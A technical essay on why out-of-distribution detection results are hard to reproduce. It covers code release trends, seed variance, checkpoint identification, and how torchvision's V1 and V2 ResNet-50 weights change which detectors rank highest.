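The team was surprised that poorly documented code didn't predict a failed reproduction, while poorly documented data did. They conclude that it doesn't much matter whether code is incomplete or badly documented, as long as it is available and readable. Two papers came with compiled programs that the team couldn't inspect, and both reproductions failed.

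The conclusion about code is weaker than it looks. Only papers with released code can have badly documented code, and the team reproduced six of those seven papers, so almost any flaw in released code will appear to go with success. Only one paper had poor code documentation as such. Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the 20 problem types, and the strongest predictor of success was unspecified random seeds. Leaving out seeds can't make a paper easier to reproduce, so this probably just reflects the availability of code. With 20 problem types and only 22 papers, a model can also fit chance patterns.

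The finding about data is more convincing, because data problems can occur whether or not the code is released. It matters for anomaly detectors whenever the test set is a modified dataset, such as the cleaned Tiny ImageNet, or a random sample that nobody recorded.

### How much authors now release

Releasing code has become far more common since those papers appeared. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Its percentages cover only the 52,328 that reported empirical work.

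| Share of empirical papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

"Open code" here means that the text mentions a link. Coakley and colleagues didn't check whether the links worked, and a fragment of the code counts the same as a complete repository. In a sample of 160 papers that the researchers labelled by hand, 89% of those the language model had marked as sharing code did share it. "Open data" includes any well-known public dataset, such as CIFAR-10.

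Descriptions of hardware have also become more common. The share of papers that include one rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018 and by 7.6 points a year from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 38 points over the second period. At three conferences in 2014 and 2016, only about a quarter of papers described their hardware. The rise was steepest at NeurIPS, which introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that checklists sped up improvements in general, but hardware descriptions did increase faster at all five conferences after each introduced its checklist or guideline.

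*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) is less encouraging. It finds that papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama, rarely disclose GPU information. The two findings may be compatible if these papers report hardware less often than average, or if requiring "GPU information" is stricter than counting any description of hardware.

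Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't rerun anything to get these figures. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data by 86%, and the share with data only by 33%, using the rates from the 30-paper study. For 2024 this gives

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

The remaining 9% of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. The apparent improvement therefore reflects only the growth in code and data sharing, because the estimate applies fixed rates from 22 papers published between 2012 and 2016. The 2024 estimate would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their 95% intervals and 78% if both were at the top. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain", but they found no better data.

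### Shared libraries

A library such as PyTorch-OOD saves researchers from writing every detector themselves. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 detectors in it as of May 2023, compared with 40 in their own OpenOOD. Such a library is most useful for comparisons, because if all the detectors use the same images, features and metric code, a gap between two of them can't come from different resizing or different versions of FPR95. The library's code also has more users than any one author's scripts would, so someone is more likely to notice an error.

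A library's version of a detector may differ from the one in the original paper. For example, if a library labels the plain distance formula "Mahalanobis", the full method of Lee and colleagues will look far worse than it was. Maintainers should run a reimplementation and the original code on the same checkpoint and compare the scores for each image before relying on the reimplementation.

A shared bug is harder to spot. If 20 papers use a metric function that handles ties wrongly, their results will all be wrong but consistent with one another. Testing the function on a small example with a known answer helps catch such bugs. On the eight scores above, a correct function must return an AUROC of 0.875, and its false positive rate at 75% will show which class it treats as positive.

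Researchers who use PyTorch-OOD's default evaluation also adopt its definition of an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues object that this evaluation favours detectors that flag normal classes shown in an unfamiliar style or quality, such as the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects in ImageNet-R and the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. A detector gets credit for flagging a cartoon of a goldfish, even though "goldfish" is one of the classifier's classes and the classifier may well label the cartoon correctly. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing benchmark, but their objection is reasonable. Whether the cartoon should count as anomalous depends on what the detector is for, and researchers who accept the default may not realise they have made that choice.

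### What a usable release contains

Method code alone leaves most of the decisions above open. A nearest-neighbour detector takes only a few lines to write, and those decisions are made in the scripts that load the images, tune $k$ and compute the metric. The team in the 30-paper study reproduced four of the five papers that came with method code but no experiment code, so a capable team can often fill the gap. But the study counted agreement with the original conclusion as success. Matching an AUROC of 95.48% to the second decimal place is much harder, and a team needs the script that produced each number in the paper to do it.

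Repositories change after publication, so authors should tag the exact version they used. Otherwise a later bug fix can alter the results, and a reader who gets a different AUROC won't know whether the fix caused it. Authors should also pin the dependencies, which means listing each package the code uses with its exact version number, so that a new release of an image library, for example, doesn't change how the code shrinks a photograph. This is still uncommon, and in the data from Coakley and colleagues, the share of papers that name their software with version numbers grew by only about 1 percentage point a year after 2019. FARR's *AI Reproducibility Minute*, a short guide from a research network, also advises noting the random seeds, the number of parallel threads and the processor.

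The release should include every test image's file name, its label as normal or anomalous, and its score under each detector. The file names show which anomalies the authors sampled. With the scores, a reader can compute FPR95 under either convention, or a metric that the authors never considered. If detector A has an AUROC of 95.5% and detector B has 95.3%, a reader with both sets of scores can also repeatedly resample the images and count how often A still has the higher AUROC. The two AUROCs alone aren't enough for this, because they don't show whether the detectors make errors on the same images. Gundersen and colleagues did something similar in their own study, saving all the results a method produced as well as the summary metrics.

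### Rerunning code and independent confirmation

*Repeatability Is Not Reproducibility*, a Ready Tensor post by the team behind Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar's paper on terminology, argues that regenerating a result from a repository does not make it reproducible, and that an independent team should verify it. Gundersen and colleagues are enthusiastic about open code but largely agree, and they also want anyone who reruns code to read and understand it.

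Independent work also benefits from released code. Suppose a team writes its own nearest-neighbour detector and gets 93.5% instead of 95.48%. The paper's description has 64 possible readings, so without the original code the team can't tell whether it has misread the paper or found an error in it. If the code is available, the team can swap in the original layer, then the original normalisation, and so on. If a single decision is responsible for the difference, the team will find it in at most six runs.

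To keep the check independent, the team should write its version from the paper and save the scores before opening the repository, because a programmer who has read the original code is likely to copy its mistakes. Reimplementing a paper this way takes time that few teams have. Gundersen and colleagues used up their 40 hours on 12 of the 22 papers without completing all the experiments. Most detector papers will never be independently reimplemented, so a rerun by someone who reads the code may be their only outside check.

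Released code can't properly reproduce a detector's published results without the original checkpoint. If a team trains a new network instead, it can't tell whether a two-point gap from the published score comes from the detector or the network.

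## Why a reported accuracy does not identify a pre-trained model

Anomaly detection papers often describe their network only by its architecture, training data and accuracy, for example a ResNet-18 that labels 94.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A second team without the checkpoint can train its own ResNet-18 to about the same accuracy. The two networks are nearly interchangeable for classifying CIFAR-10 images, but they may not be for anomaly detection. In one experiment, the same detector's AUROC varied by 50 percentage points between networks of almost equal accuracy.

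### What accuracy leaves open

A post-hoc detector computes its score from the logits or features, whereas accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose two networks classify the same image into one of ten classes. The first gives the correct class a logit of 9 and the others 0, while the second gives the correct class 1 and the others 0. Both label the image correctly, but the maximum softmax probability is 0.999 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

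Training constrains a network more tightly than accuracy does, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, also rewards a high probability for the correct class. But the loss depends on the features only through the logits, and ten logits can't determine 512 features. Take any direction $n$ in feature space for which $w_c^\top n = 0$ for every class $c$. Moving the features by any amount $t$ along it leaves every logit unchanged:

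$$w_c^\top\bigl(f(x) + t\,n\bigr) + b_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c = \ell_c(x)$$

With 512 features and ten classes, the features can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. Two networks could therefore give identical logits for every image, and so have the same loss and accuracy, while their features differ along all of these directions. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors measure distances along these directions too.

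Real networks are more constrained than the algebra requires. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) note that the features of the training images often gather in a subspace with about one dimension per class, a phenomenon called neural collapse. They add that it is unclear whether anomalous inputs reliably fall outside that subspace.

Training constrains a network's outputs least on anomalies. A CIFAR-10 classifier isn't trained on house numbers, so the loss doesn't determine the logits or features it gives them. Two networks could make the same predictions on every CIFAR-10 image, while one might assign low confidence to every house number and the other might label them all as trucks with high confidence. In principle, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability could then be 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. This problem therefore affects logit-based detectors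 too.

### What accuracy can still check

Accuracy is still a quick test of whether a team has loaded the right file. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 94.21% means 9,421 correct labels, and the original checkpoint should give the same count, except perhaps for an image or two whose top two logits are almost equal. A team that gets 9,390 probably has the wrong checkpoint or is preparing the images differently, and it should find the cause before running any detector.

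A match in accuracy is stronger evidence when more digits match. Suppose the number of correctly classified images has a standard deviation of 27 across seeds, as in the experiment below. Two networks trained from different seeds would get exactly the same number right only about 1% of the time, so an exact match is decent evidence that the weights are right. If the paper gives only "94%", a network from another seed would match it about 85% of the time. Even an exact match doesn't show whether the team prepares the anomalous images correctly or takes the features from the right layer, because neither affects accuracy.

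If a newly trained network matches the reported accuracy, that shows only that training went about as well as in the original. A large mismatch is more informative. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was 87.06%, seven points below that of Sun and colleagues' network. A Mahalanobis detector on Ray's network reached an AUROC of only 60.66% on house numbers, compared with the 97.80% that Sun and colleagues reported. The detectors may differ too, so this doesn't prove that the network caused the difference, but the lower accuracy is a good reason not to compare the two results directly.

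### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Networks of equal accuracy can differ, and Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski measured by how much in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023). As far as they knew, nobody had previously raised the problem of replicating the experiments behind new OOD detectors.

The experiment used ten ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seed. It also used ten MobileNet-v2 networks, a compact design, trained the same way on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The anomalies were house numbers from SVHN and images from whichever CIFAR collection the network had not trained on.

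They tested seven detectors on each network. The three logit-based detectors were the maximum softmax probability; max-logit, which uses the largest logit without converting it to a probability; and energy, which combines all the logits into $-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}$. The four feature-based detectors were nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely the training vectors surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. One version uses Euclidean distance and the other uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

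The table gives the gap between each detector's best and worst AUROC, in percentage points. The last column comes from a text experiment with eight seeds, described below.

| Detector | ResNet, SVHN | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, SVHN | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | BERT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.28 | 1.34 | 15.06 | 1.03 | 35.68 |
| Max logit | 4.76 | 1.28 | 17.37 | 1.92 | 23.16 |
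| Energy | 4.77 | 1.29 | 17.98 | 2.09 | 23.18 |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.02 | 24.13 | 23.03 | 4.27 | 14.76 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.01 | 21.53 | 20.44 | 8.37 | 8.27 |
| LOF (Euclidean) | 27.81 | 13.09 | 11.50 | 5.23 | 11.04 |
| LOF (cosine) | 22.39 | 9.07 | 10.23 | 6.40 | 11.16 |

The ten ResNets had a mean CIFAR-10 accuracy of 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. On house numbers, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 85.77 ± 1.09, while the nearest-neighbour detector had 76.84 ± 14.89. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC differed by 50.02 points between its best and worst networks. Since AUROC can't exceed 100%, the detector scored below 50% on the worst network, which is worse than random guessing, even though that network classified CIFAR-10 about as well as the others.

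One failed training run could produce most of that spread, but the rankings suggest a broader problem. Depending on the seed, nearest neighbour ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors, so a researcher who trained a single network could have reported it as the best or the worst. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.01, about the same as if the rank were drawn at random from the seven places.

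Given these figures, a second team could also conclude little from its own result. Under the earlier rule for one further run, an AUROC between 83.2% and 88.4% would agree with the ten results for the maximum softmax probability. For the nearest-neighbour detector, any AUROC above about 42% would agree, so almost any result would count as agreement.

Logit-based detectors were sometimes unstable. On MobileNet, their AUROCs for house numbers varied by 15 to 18 points, more than those of either version of LOF. When the anomalies came from CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of the same detectors on the same networks varied by about 2 points or less.

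The choice of anomalous images mattered much less than the seed. Szyc and colleagues tested a trained network on 100 random samples of 10,000 anomalous images, drawn from 72,000 images of house numbers or 50,000 CIFAR images. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.27 points for every detector, and the largest spread was 1.5 points. With samples of 1,000 images, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, but still small compared with most values in the table.

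### One architecture name, several networks

An architecture's name only partly identifies a model. Szyc and colleagues also compared three public implementations of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110, all of which a paper might call "ResNet". Networks with that name can differ greatly. For example, ResNet-101 normally ends in 2,048 features, while the original CIFAR version of ResNet-110 ends in 64.

| Implementation | Accuracy | Max logit | Nearest neighbour | Best detector |
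|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 94.50 | 88.99 | 92.54 | Nearest neighbour |
| Type 1 | 93.64 | 80.05 | 93.61 | Nearest neighbour |
| Type 2 | 92.91 | 70.13 | 88.94 | LOF (cosine) |

The detection results are AUROCs on house numbers. The max-logit detector's score fell by 19 points from the first network to the last. Accuracy fell in the same order, by 1.6 points, so the comparison does not hold accuracy constant. It also used only one network of each type, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the max-logit detector's score varied by less than 5 points across ten seeds in the seed test.

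A cleaner example comes from their test of augmentation, the random alterations that researchers make to training images. They trained one ResNet with rectangles blanked out of its images (CoarseDropout) and another on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels (MixUp). The accuracies were almost identical, and the AUROCs on house numbers were not:

| Augmentation | Accuracy | Max softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
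|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoarseDropout | 89.27 | 85.59 | 87.74 | 61.16 | 60.26 |
| MixUp | 89.41 | 88.62 | 29.08 | 84.39 | 89.25 |

The energy detector scores 27 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector with CoarseDropout, but 60 points lower with MixUp, where it does far worse than guessing. Some of the change in the nearest-neighbour result could be chance, given how much the seed affects it, but the energy detector's result varied by less than 5 points across seeds.

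Even a single training run produces several networks of equal accuracy. Szyc and colleagues saved the network after each pass through the data and ran the detectors on every saved version. Late in training, accuracy barely changed, but the AUROC on house numbers still fluctuated enough to change which detector was best. The AUROC on the other CIFAR collection was stable. So if a paper states only "we trained to convergence", readers can't tell which checkpoint it used, even if they know the seed.

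### Testing the proposed explanation

Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the difference between a classifier and a model of the data. A retrained classifier separates the classes equally well, but a feature-based detector must also estimate where each class lies from few points in many dimensions. Their ResNet had about 2,000 features and only 5,000 training images per class. They note that it had the most features of any network in the study and that its feature-based detectors varied far more than its logit-based ones.

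Scarce data can't be the whole cause, because every run used the same training images. It could only make a detector more sensitive to the feature changes that retraining causes. The MobileNet results also seem to conflict with this explanation. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and MobileNet-v2 normally has 1,280 features, so each class has far fewer images per feature than in the ResNet experiment. Yet all four feature-based detectors varied less on MobileNet, for both kinds of anomaly. One could reply that the total number of images matters more, because the nearest-neighbour detector searches all 50,000 training images and the Mahalanobis detector pools them into one covariance matrix. The ResNet would then have the harder problem, because it has more features.

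The text experiment is harder to reconcile. It used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort news articles into world, sports and business news, and treated science and technology articles as anomalies. Fine-tuning the whole model with eight seeds gave an accuracy of 97.49 ± 0.11%. BERT's weights were already trained, so the seeds presumably affected only the new final layer and the random choices made during fine-tuning.

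Detection still varied widely, but the order of stability reversed. The maximum softmax probability was the least stable detector, with a spread of 35.68 points, and the Mahalanobis detector was the most stable, with 8.27. Szyc and colleagues say the conclusions are the same as for images. This is true of their main conclusion, that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal detection. But their explanation doesn't show why logit-based detectors would be so unstable, because those detectors don't build a model of the classes.

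The lack of anomalies in training explains both patterns more easily. The fine-tuning data doesn't determine how a classifier for world, sports and business news should treat an article about a software company, so networks trained with different seeds might differ in how confidently they classify it as business news. House numbers are similarly unlike anything in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. CIFAR images from other classes resemble the training images more closely, which may be why results on them were usually steadier. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't explain why features were less stable than logits in one network and more stable in another.

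### Later results with less variation

Seleznova and colleagues later reported that their OOD detector, GradPCA, stays stable across training runs, though they cite 2024 work by Fang and colleagues as evidence that OOD detection can be surprisingly sensitive to the seed. GradPCA uses gradients, which describe how the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly. It averages the gradients for each class, finds the main directions in which these averages vary, and scores an input by how much of its gradient lies in those directions. Seleznova and colleagues argue that well-trained networks generally develop this gradient structure, which would explain the stability.

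Ray tested a different detector on a modified ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. The models' accuracy was 93.44 ± 0.13%. The detector's AUROC, averaged over three anomalous datasets, was 93.37 ± 0.85%, ranging from 92.09% to 94.48% across the five runs. On house numbers alone it was 92.33 ± 1.34%. The comparable standard deviation for the Mahalanobis detector in the experiments of Szyc and colleagues was 6.29 points, nearly five times Ray's 1.34.

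The detector is one possible reason for the gap. Ray's detector combines a Mahalanobis distance with two other measures using a small additional network, which he trained on 5,000 images of house numbers and on random noise. He tested it on different house numbers, but it had still learned how each new classifier represents house numbers, and this probably corrected for some of the differences between seeds. This can't be the full explanation, because the detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.39 points on CIFAR-100, which was not in its training data, compared with 2.13 points on random noise, which was.

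The training recipe may matter more. Ray's classifier used CenterLoss, an extra term in the loss function that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre and so leaves them less free to vary. There are also signs that the ten ResNets with the 50-point spread were not especially well trained. In a separate test, Szyc and colleagues kept the architecture but split the CIFAR-10 images into training and test sets in ten different ways. The nearest-neighbour AUROC on house numbers varied by only 11.68 points around a mean of 86.66%, although new splits should add variation. The mean accuracy was 94.41%, 1.7 points higher than in the seed test. That difference is about six times the standard deviation within either group, so something besides the split probably differed.

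This suggests that 50 points is probably a bad case rather than a typical one. But a spread of 12 points is still several times larger than the improvements that detector papers usually report. In the benchmark results that Szyc and colleagues collected, the best detector led the second best by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

The anomalous dataset also affects the comparison. House numbers produced the largest spreads in their image experiments, and Ray's reported average includes two other datasets, which smooths out variation on any one of them. Comparisons between seed tests should therefore use results for the same anomalies.

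Even Ray's smaller variation is large enough to affect his main conclusion. He found that removing CenterLoss raised the average AUROC from 93.66% to 94.83% while slightly lowering accuracy, and he concluded that CenterLoss harms detection. He made that comparison with one seed. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.85 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

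$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.85 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

This is about the size of the improvement he found. CenterLoss may well be harmful, but two runs can't establish it.

### Equal accuracy from different training recipes

A second team that knows only a network's architecture and accuracy may choose a different learning rate, augmentation or pre-training dataset, all of which can change the network more than a different seed does. Seleznova and colleagues compared pairs of networks with similar architectures and matched accuracies. In each pair, one network was pre-trained on a large general image dataset and the other was trained only on the target dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the energy detector's AUROC was 72.3% on the pre-trained network and 95.16% on the other, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 98.19% and 87.63%. The two networks were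 a 50-layer and a 34-layer ResNet, so pre-training was not the only difference, but no one could have predicted from their accuracies that the better detector would change.

Smaller changes in training can matter as much. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, evaluated 296 vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with ImageNet as the normal data. For many of them, the Mahalanobis detector's result on simple synthetic images depended on the fine-tuning learning rate. When the same pre-trained weights were fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01, the false positive rate was usually near 0%, but at 0.03 it was never below 30%. The resulting networks could be equally accurate. Some networks with over 84% accuracy failed badly on these images, while some with only 79% handled them almost perfectly.

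In other parts of the same study, accuracy predicted detection well. For transformers trained only on ImageNet, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the max-logit detector's performance on photographs of unfamiliar objects. Whether accuracy predicts detection therefore depends on the detector, the anomalies and the training.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the largest controlled test. It evaluates 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The eight anomalous datasets range from photographs similar to the normal data to handwritten digits and synthetic images. Because the architecture and normal data stayed fixed, neither could account for differences in a detector's results between networks.

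As accuracy rose, detection first improved and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), −0.082 for those above it, and 0.04 for all networks together. Most networks in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs and lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The initial improvement may therefore reflect adversarial training more than any general benefit of accuracy.

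Krumpl and colleagues give p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations, but a correlation of 0.04 among 56 networks would be indistinguishable from zero. They presumably counted each combination of network, detector and dataset as a separate observation, for a total of $56 \times 21 \times 8 = 9{,}408$. Results from the same network aren't independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty. Pooling also lowers the correlation, because much of the variation comes from some anomalies being harder to detect than others, which accuracy can't predict. The near-zero overall correlation is good evidence against a simple rule that more accurate networks detect anomalies better, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant for every detector.

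Their results also make it possible to estimate how much accuracy contributes directly. If $a$ is the accuracy, the normal test images consist of a share $a$ that the network labels correctly and a share $1-a$ that it gets wrong, so the AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs for separating correctly classified and misclassified normal images, respectively, from the anomalies. For the maximum softmax probability, they averaged 90.72% and 67.70%, because this detector tends to flag misclassified normal images as anomalies. If both stayed fixed, one more percentage point of accuracy would add 0.23 points to the AUROC. For GRAM, a detector that uses correlations between features in several layers, they averaged 89.67% and 89.66%, so extra accuracy would add almost nothing.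 The larger differences between networks must come from changes in $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$, which cannot be inferred from accuracy.

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. Anomaly category accounted for 34%, and the interaction between network and detector for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector on its own. Changing the training recipe therefore mostly changes which detectors work well, and has less effect on how well detectors work overall. Each recipe had only one network, so some of this interaction may come from the random seed.

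Several detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, where researchers usually develop and test new detectors. Both adjust unusually strong activations, and newer training recipes change how strong activations are. GRAM depends less on the absolute size of activations and lost only 1.74 points on average when moved from the standard network to the others. A detector that leads on the standard checkpoint may therefore fall behind on a more accurate ResNet-50, even with identical code and test images.

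## How to specify the network, and when one checkpoint is not enough

Detection results depend on the network, so they are hard to reproduce when a paper doesn't specify which network it used. Authors need to publish the weight file or point to a public copy, and say how they ran the network.

### What identifies a network

A hash identifies a weight file most precisely. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one weight gives a different string. If the second team's copy has the same hash, the team has the right file. A mismatch is less conclusive, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. Weights from a public library usually have a version tag too. A tag is easier to read than a hash, but it identifies the weights reliably only if the maintainers never change the file it refers to.

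A checkpoint file usually contains the weights but not the architecture code, and the wrong code can load them without an error. For example, some blocks of a ResNet-50 halve the resolution of their input. The original design does this in the block's first convolution, while torchvision, a widely used library of image models, does it in the second. The weights have the same shapes in both versions, so a file from one loads into the other but produces different features. The network also has to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, a ResNet normalises its activations with statistics from the current batch, so an image's score would depend on the other images in the batch.

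The input transforms (resizing, cropping and normalisation) are also part of the network's specification. Krumpl and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped it to 224 by 224 for all 56 networks. This treats the networks alike, but it may not match the settings each network's publisher recommends. Using either uniform or recommended settings is reasonable if the paper states which it used.

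Numerical precision matters because many people run networks in 16-bit formats to save memory. One such format, bfloat16, stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If two images have largest logits of 20.01 and 20.05, both are stored as 20, so the max-logit detector can no longer rank them.

Authors can let others check all of this at once by publishing the logits and feature vectors for about ten test images. If a second team gets the same numbers to five digits, its weights, code, transforms and precision are almost certainly right. Accuracy is a weaker check, but it needs no extra files. Zhang and colleagues report 76.18% accuracy for their ImageNet ResNet-50, and Krumpl and colleagues report 76.19% for their standard one. The difference is about five images out of 50,000, so they probably used the same weights with some small difference in the images or their preparation.

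Zhang and colleagues print an example script of about ten lines that covers most of these points. It imports the architecture from their own library, loads torchvision's IMAGENET1K_V1 weights, applies the transforms that come with them and switches the network to evaluation mode. It doesn't check the hash or pin the library versions, which a careful release would also do.

### Two sets of weights under one name

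That script needs the tag because torchvision has a second set of ResNet-50 weights, V2. Both sets were trained on ImageNet, so "a torchvision ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet" could refer to either. A script that requests the library's default weights gets whichever set the maintainers currently prefer.

Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran the same detectors on both. They used the ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, with two near and three far anomalous datasets, and averaged the near and far AUROCs. The table below shows their results, including the energy and GEN figures from the paper's supplement. The last column is for a repaired version of V2, described below.

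| | V1 | V2 | V2 with a retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 76.18 | 80.92 | 80.31 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | 83.10 |
| Max logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

ASH removes weak activations and rescales the rest before computing a logit-based score. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images. GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are.

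The V2 checkpoint is almost five points more accurate than V1, but every detector does worse on it. ASH and energy fall nearly to random guessing. The ranking also changes, with NNGuide dropping from first to fourth and nearest neighbour rising from last to second. Two teams that both report using torchvision's ResNet-50 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether NNGuide or nearest neighbour is better.

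The other architectures show a similar pattern. With the max-logit detector, moving from V1 to V2 weights lowered the average AUROC by 3.0 points for MobileNetV2, about 8 for ResNeXt-50 and RegNet, and 16.4 for WideResNet-50, while accuracy rose for all of them. However, MobileNetV2's AUROC on the near datasets improved by 1.9 points.

However, the tag alone doesn't determine the result. For the V1 weights, the max-logit, energy and nearest-neighbour averages in the table agree with those of Zhang and colleagues to within 0.01 points. But for ASH, Zhang and colleagues' figures average 86.96, about three points higher than Xiong and colleagues' 83.97. If both teams loaded the same file, the gap must come from the detector's settings or code.

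### Why the newer weights do worse

The V2 weights come from a longer training recipe with several additions. To find out which additions made anomaly detection worse, Xiong and colleagues added one change at a time to the V1 recipe. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with three seeds for each version.

Label smoothing and mixup, which both alter the training labels, clearly hurt the max-logit detector. Label smoothing takes a small share of each label, typically 10%, from the correct class and spreads it equally over all classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and the mixup setting tested here also includes CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The average AUROC fell from 87.0% to 84.0% with one of the two and to 85.1% with the other. It isn't clear which was worse, because the main paper attributes the 84.0% to mixup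 and the supplement attributes it to label smoothing. Blanking out rectangles or altering colours and shapes at random changed the AUROC by less than 0.3 points. Longer training and the other changes to the training procedure didn't hurt much either.

Label smoothing limits how large the correct logit needs to become. With 1,000 classes and 10% smoothing, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The network matches these targets when the correct logit exceeds the others by

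$$\ln\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

A larger gap would increase the loss. Without smoothing, a larger gap always reduces it.

Smaller logits aren't harmful in themselves, because halving every image's largest logit would leave their order unchanged. The problem is that the logits of normal images shrink more. Suppose the largest logit shrinks by a share $r_i$ for normal images and $r_o$ for anomalies. A normal image with an original largest logit of $s_i$ still scores as more normal than an anomaly with $s_o$ only if

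$$(1-r_i)\,s_i > (1-r_o)\,s_o$$

The detector ranks $s_i = 10$ and $s_o = 8$ correctly, but if $s_i$ shrinks by 40% and $s_o$ by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the order reverses. Xiong and colleagues measured this uneven shrinkage in networks trained with label smoothing or mixup. Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that the shrinkage is the same for every image in a group, but the measured AUROCs fell as it predicts.

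The repaired network in the table provides stronger evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept V2's features and retrained only its last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. This restored the max-logit detector to its V1 level and nearly restored energy. Nearest neighbour didn't change because it doesn't use the last layer. NNGuide recovered only about half its loss, so the V2 recipe probably made the features worse too. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including the V2 recipe, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits.

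This explanation doesn't apply equally to all logit-based detectors. GEN lost less than a point on V2, and the maximum softmax probability lost about 3.6 points from Zhang and colleagues' V1 figures to Xiong and colleagues' V2 figures. Both use probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on the logits' overall level, which may be why it lost 30 points.

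The V2 recipe does not always hurt detection. On CIFAR-10, it left the max-logit average almost unchanged, at 89.1% compared with 89.3%, and raised the nearest-neighbour average from 91.8% to 95.0%. Random colour and shape changes, which had made little difference on ImageNet-200, improved the max-logit result on CIFAR-10 by more than 4 points and may have offset the harm from the label changes. A reader can't predict from the recipe alone how a detector will perform on a new dataset.

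The repair also shows that changing a small part of a network can invalidate a comparison. The last layer holds about 2 million of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights. Retraining it changed accuracy by only 0.6 points but the energy detector's AUROC by 29 points. Authors who fine-tune a public checkpoint, even just its last layer, should therefore publish the new file.

### Models that stay on a company's servers

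None of this is possible when a company runs the model on its own servers and offers only the outputs. In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing model, that it would shut down access within days. After researchers objected, it kept Codex available to approved researchers, so other teams then needed OpenAI's permission to repeat a published experiment. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for newer products, so the name no longer identifies the model.

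A model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. The research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open model, through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, accuracy ranged from about 80% to below 40%. With 198 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a sampling error of about 3 points, far too small to explain the gap. Epoch AI traced errors to empty or cut-off responses, rate limits, response length limits lower than advertised, and settings that didn't reach the model correctly. Newer models tended to do worse than established ones.

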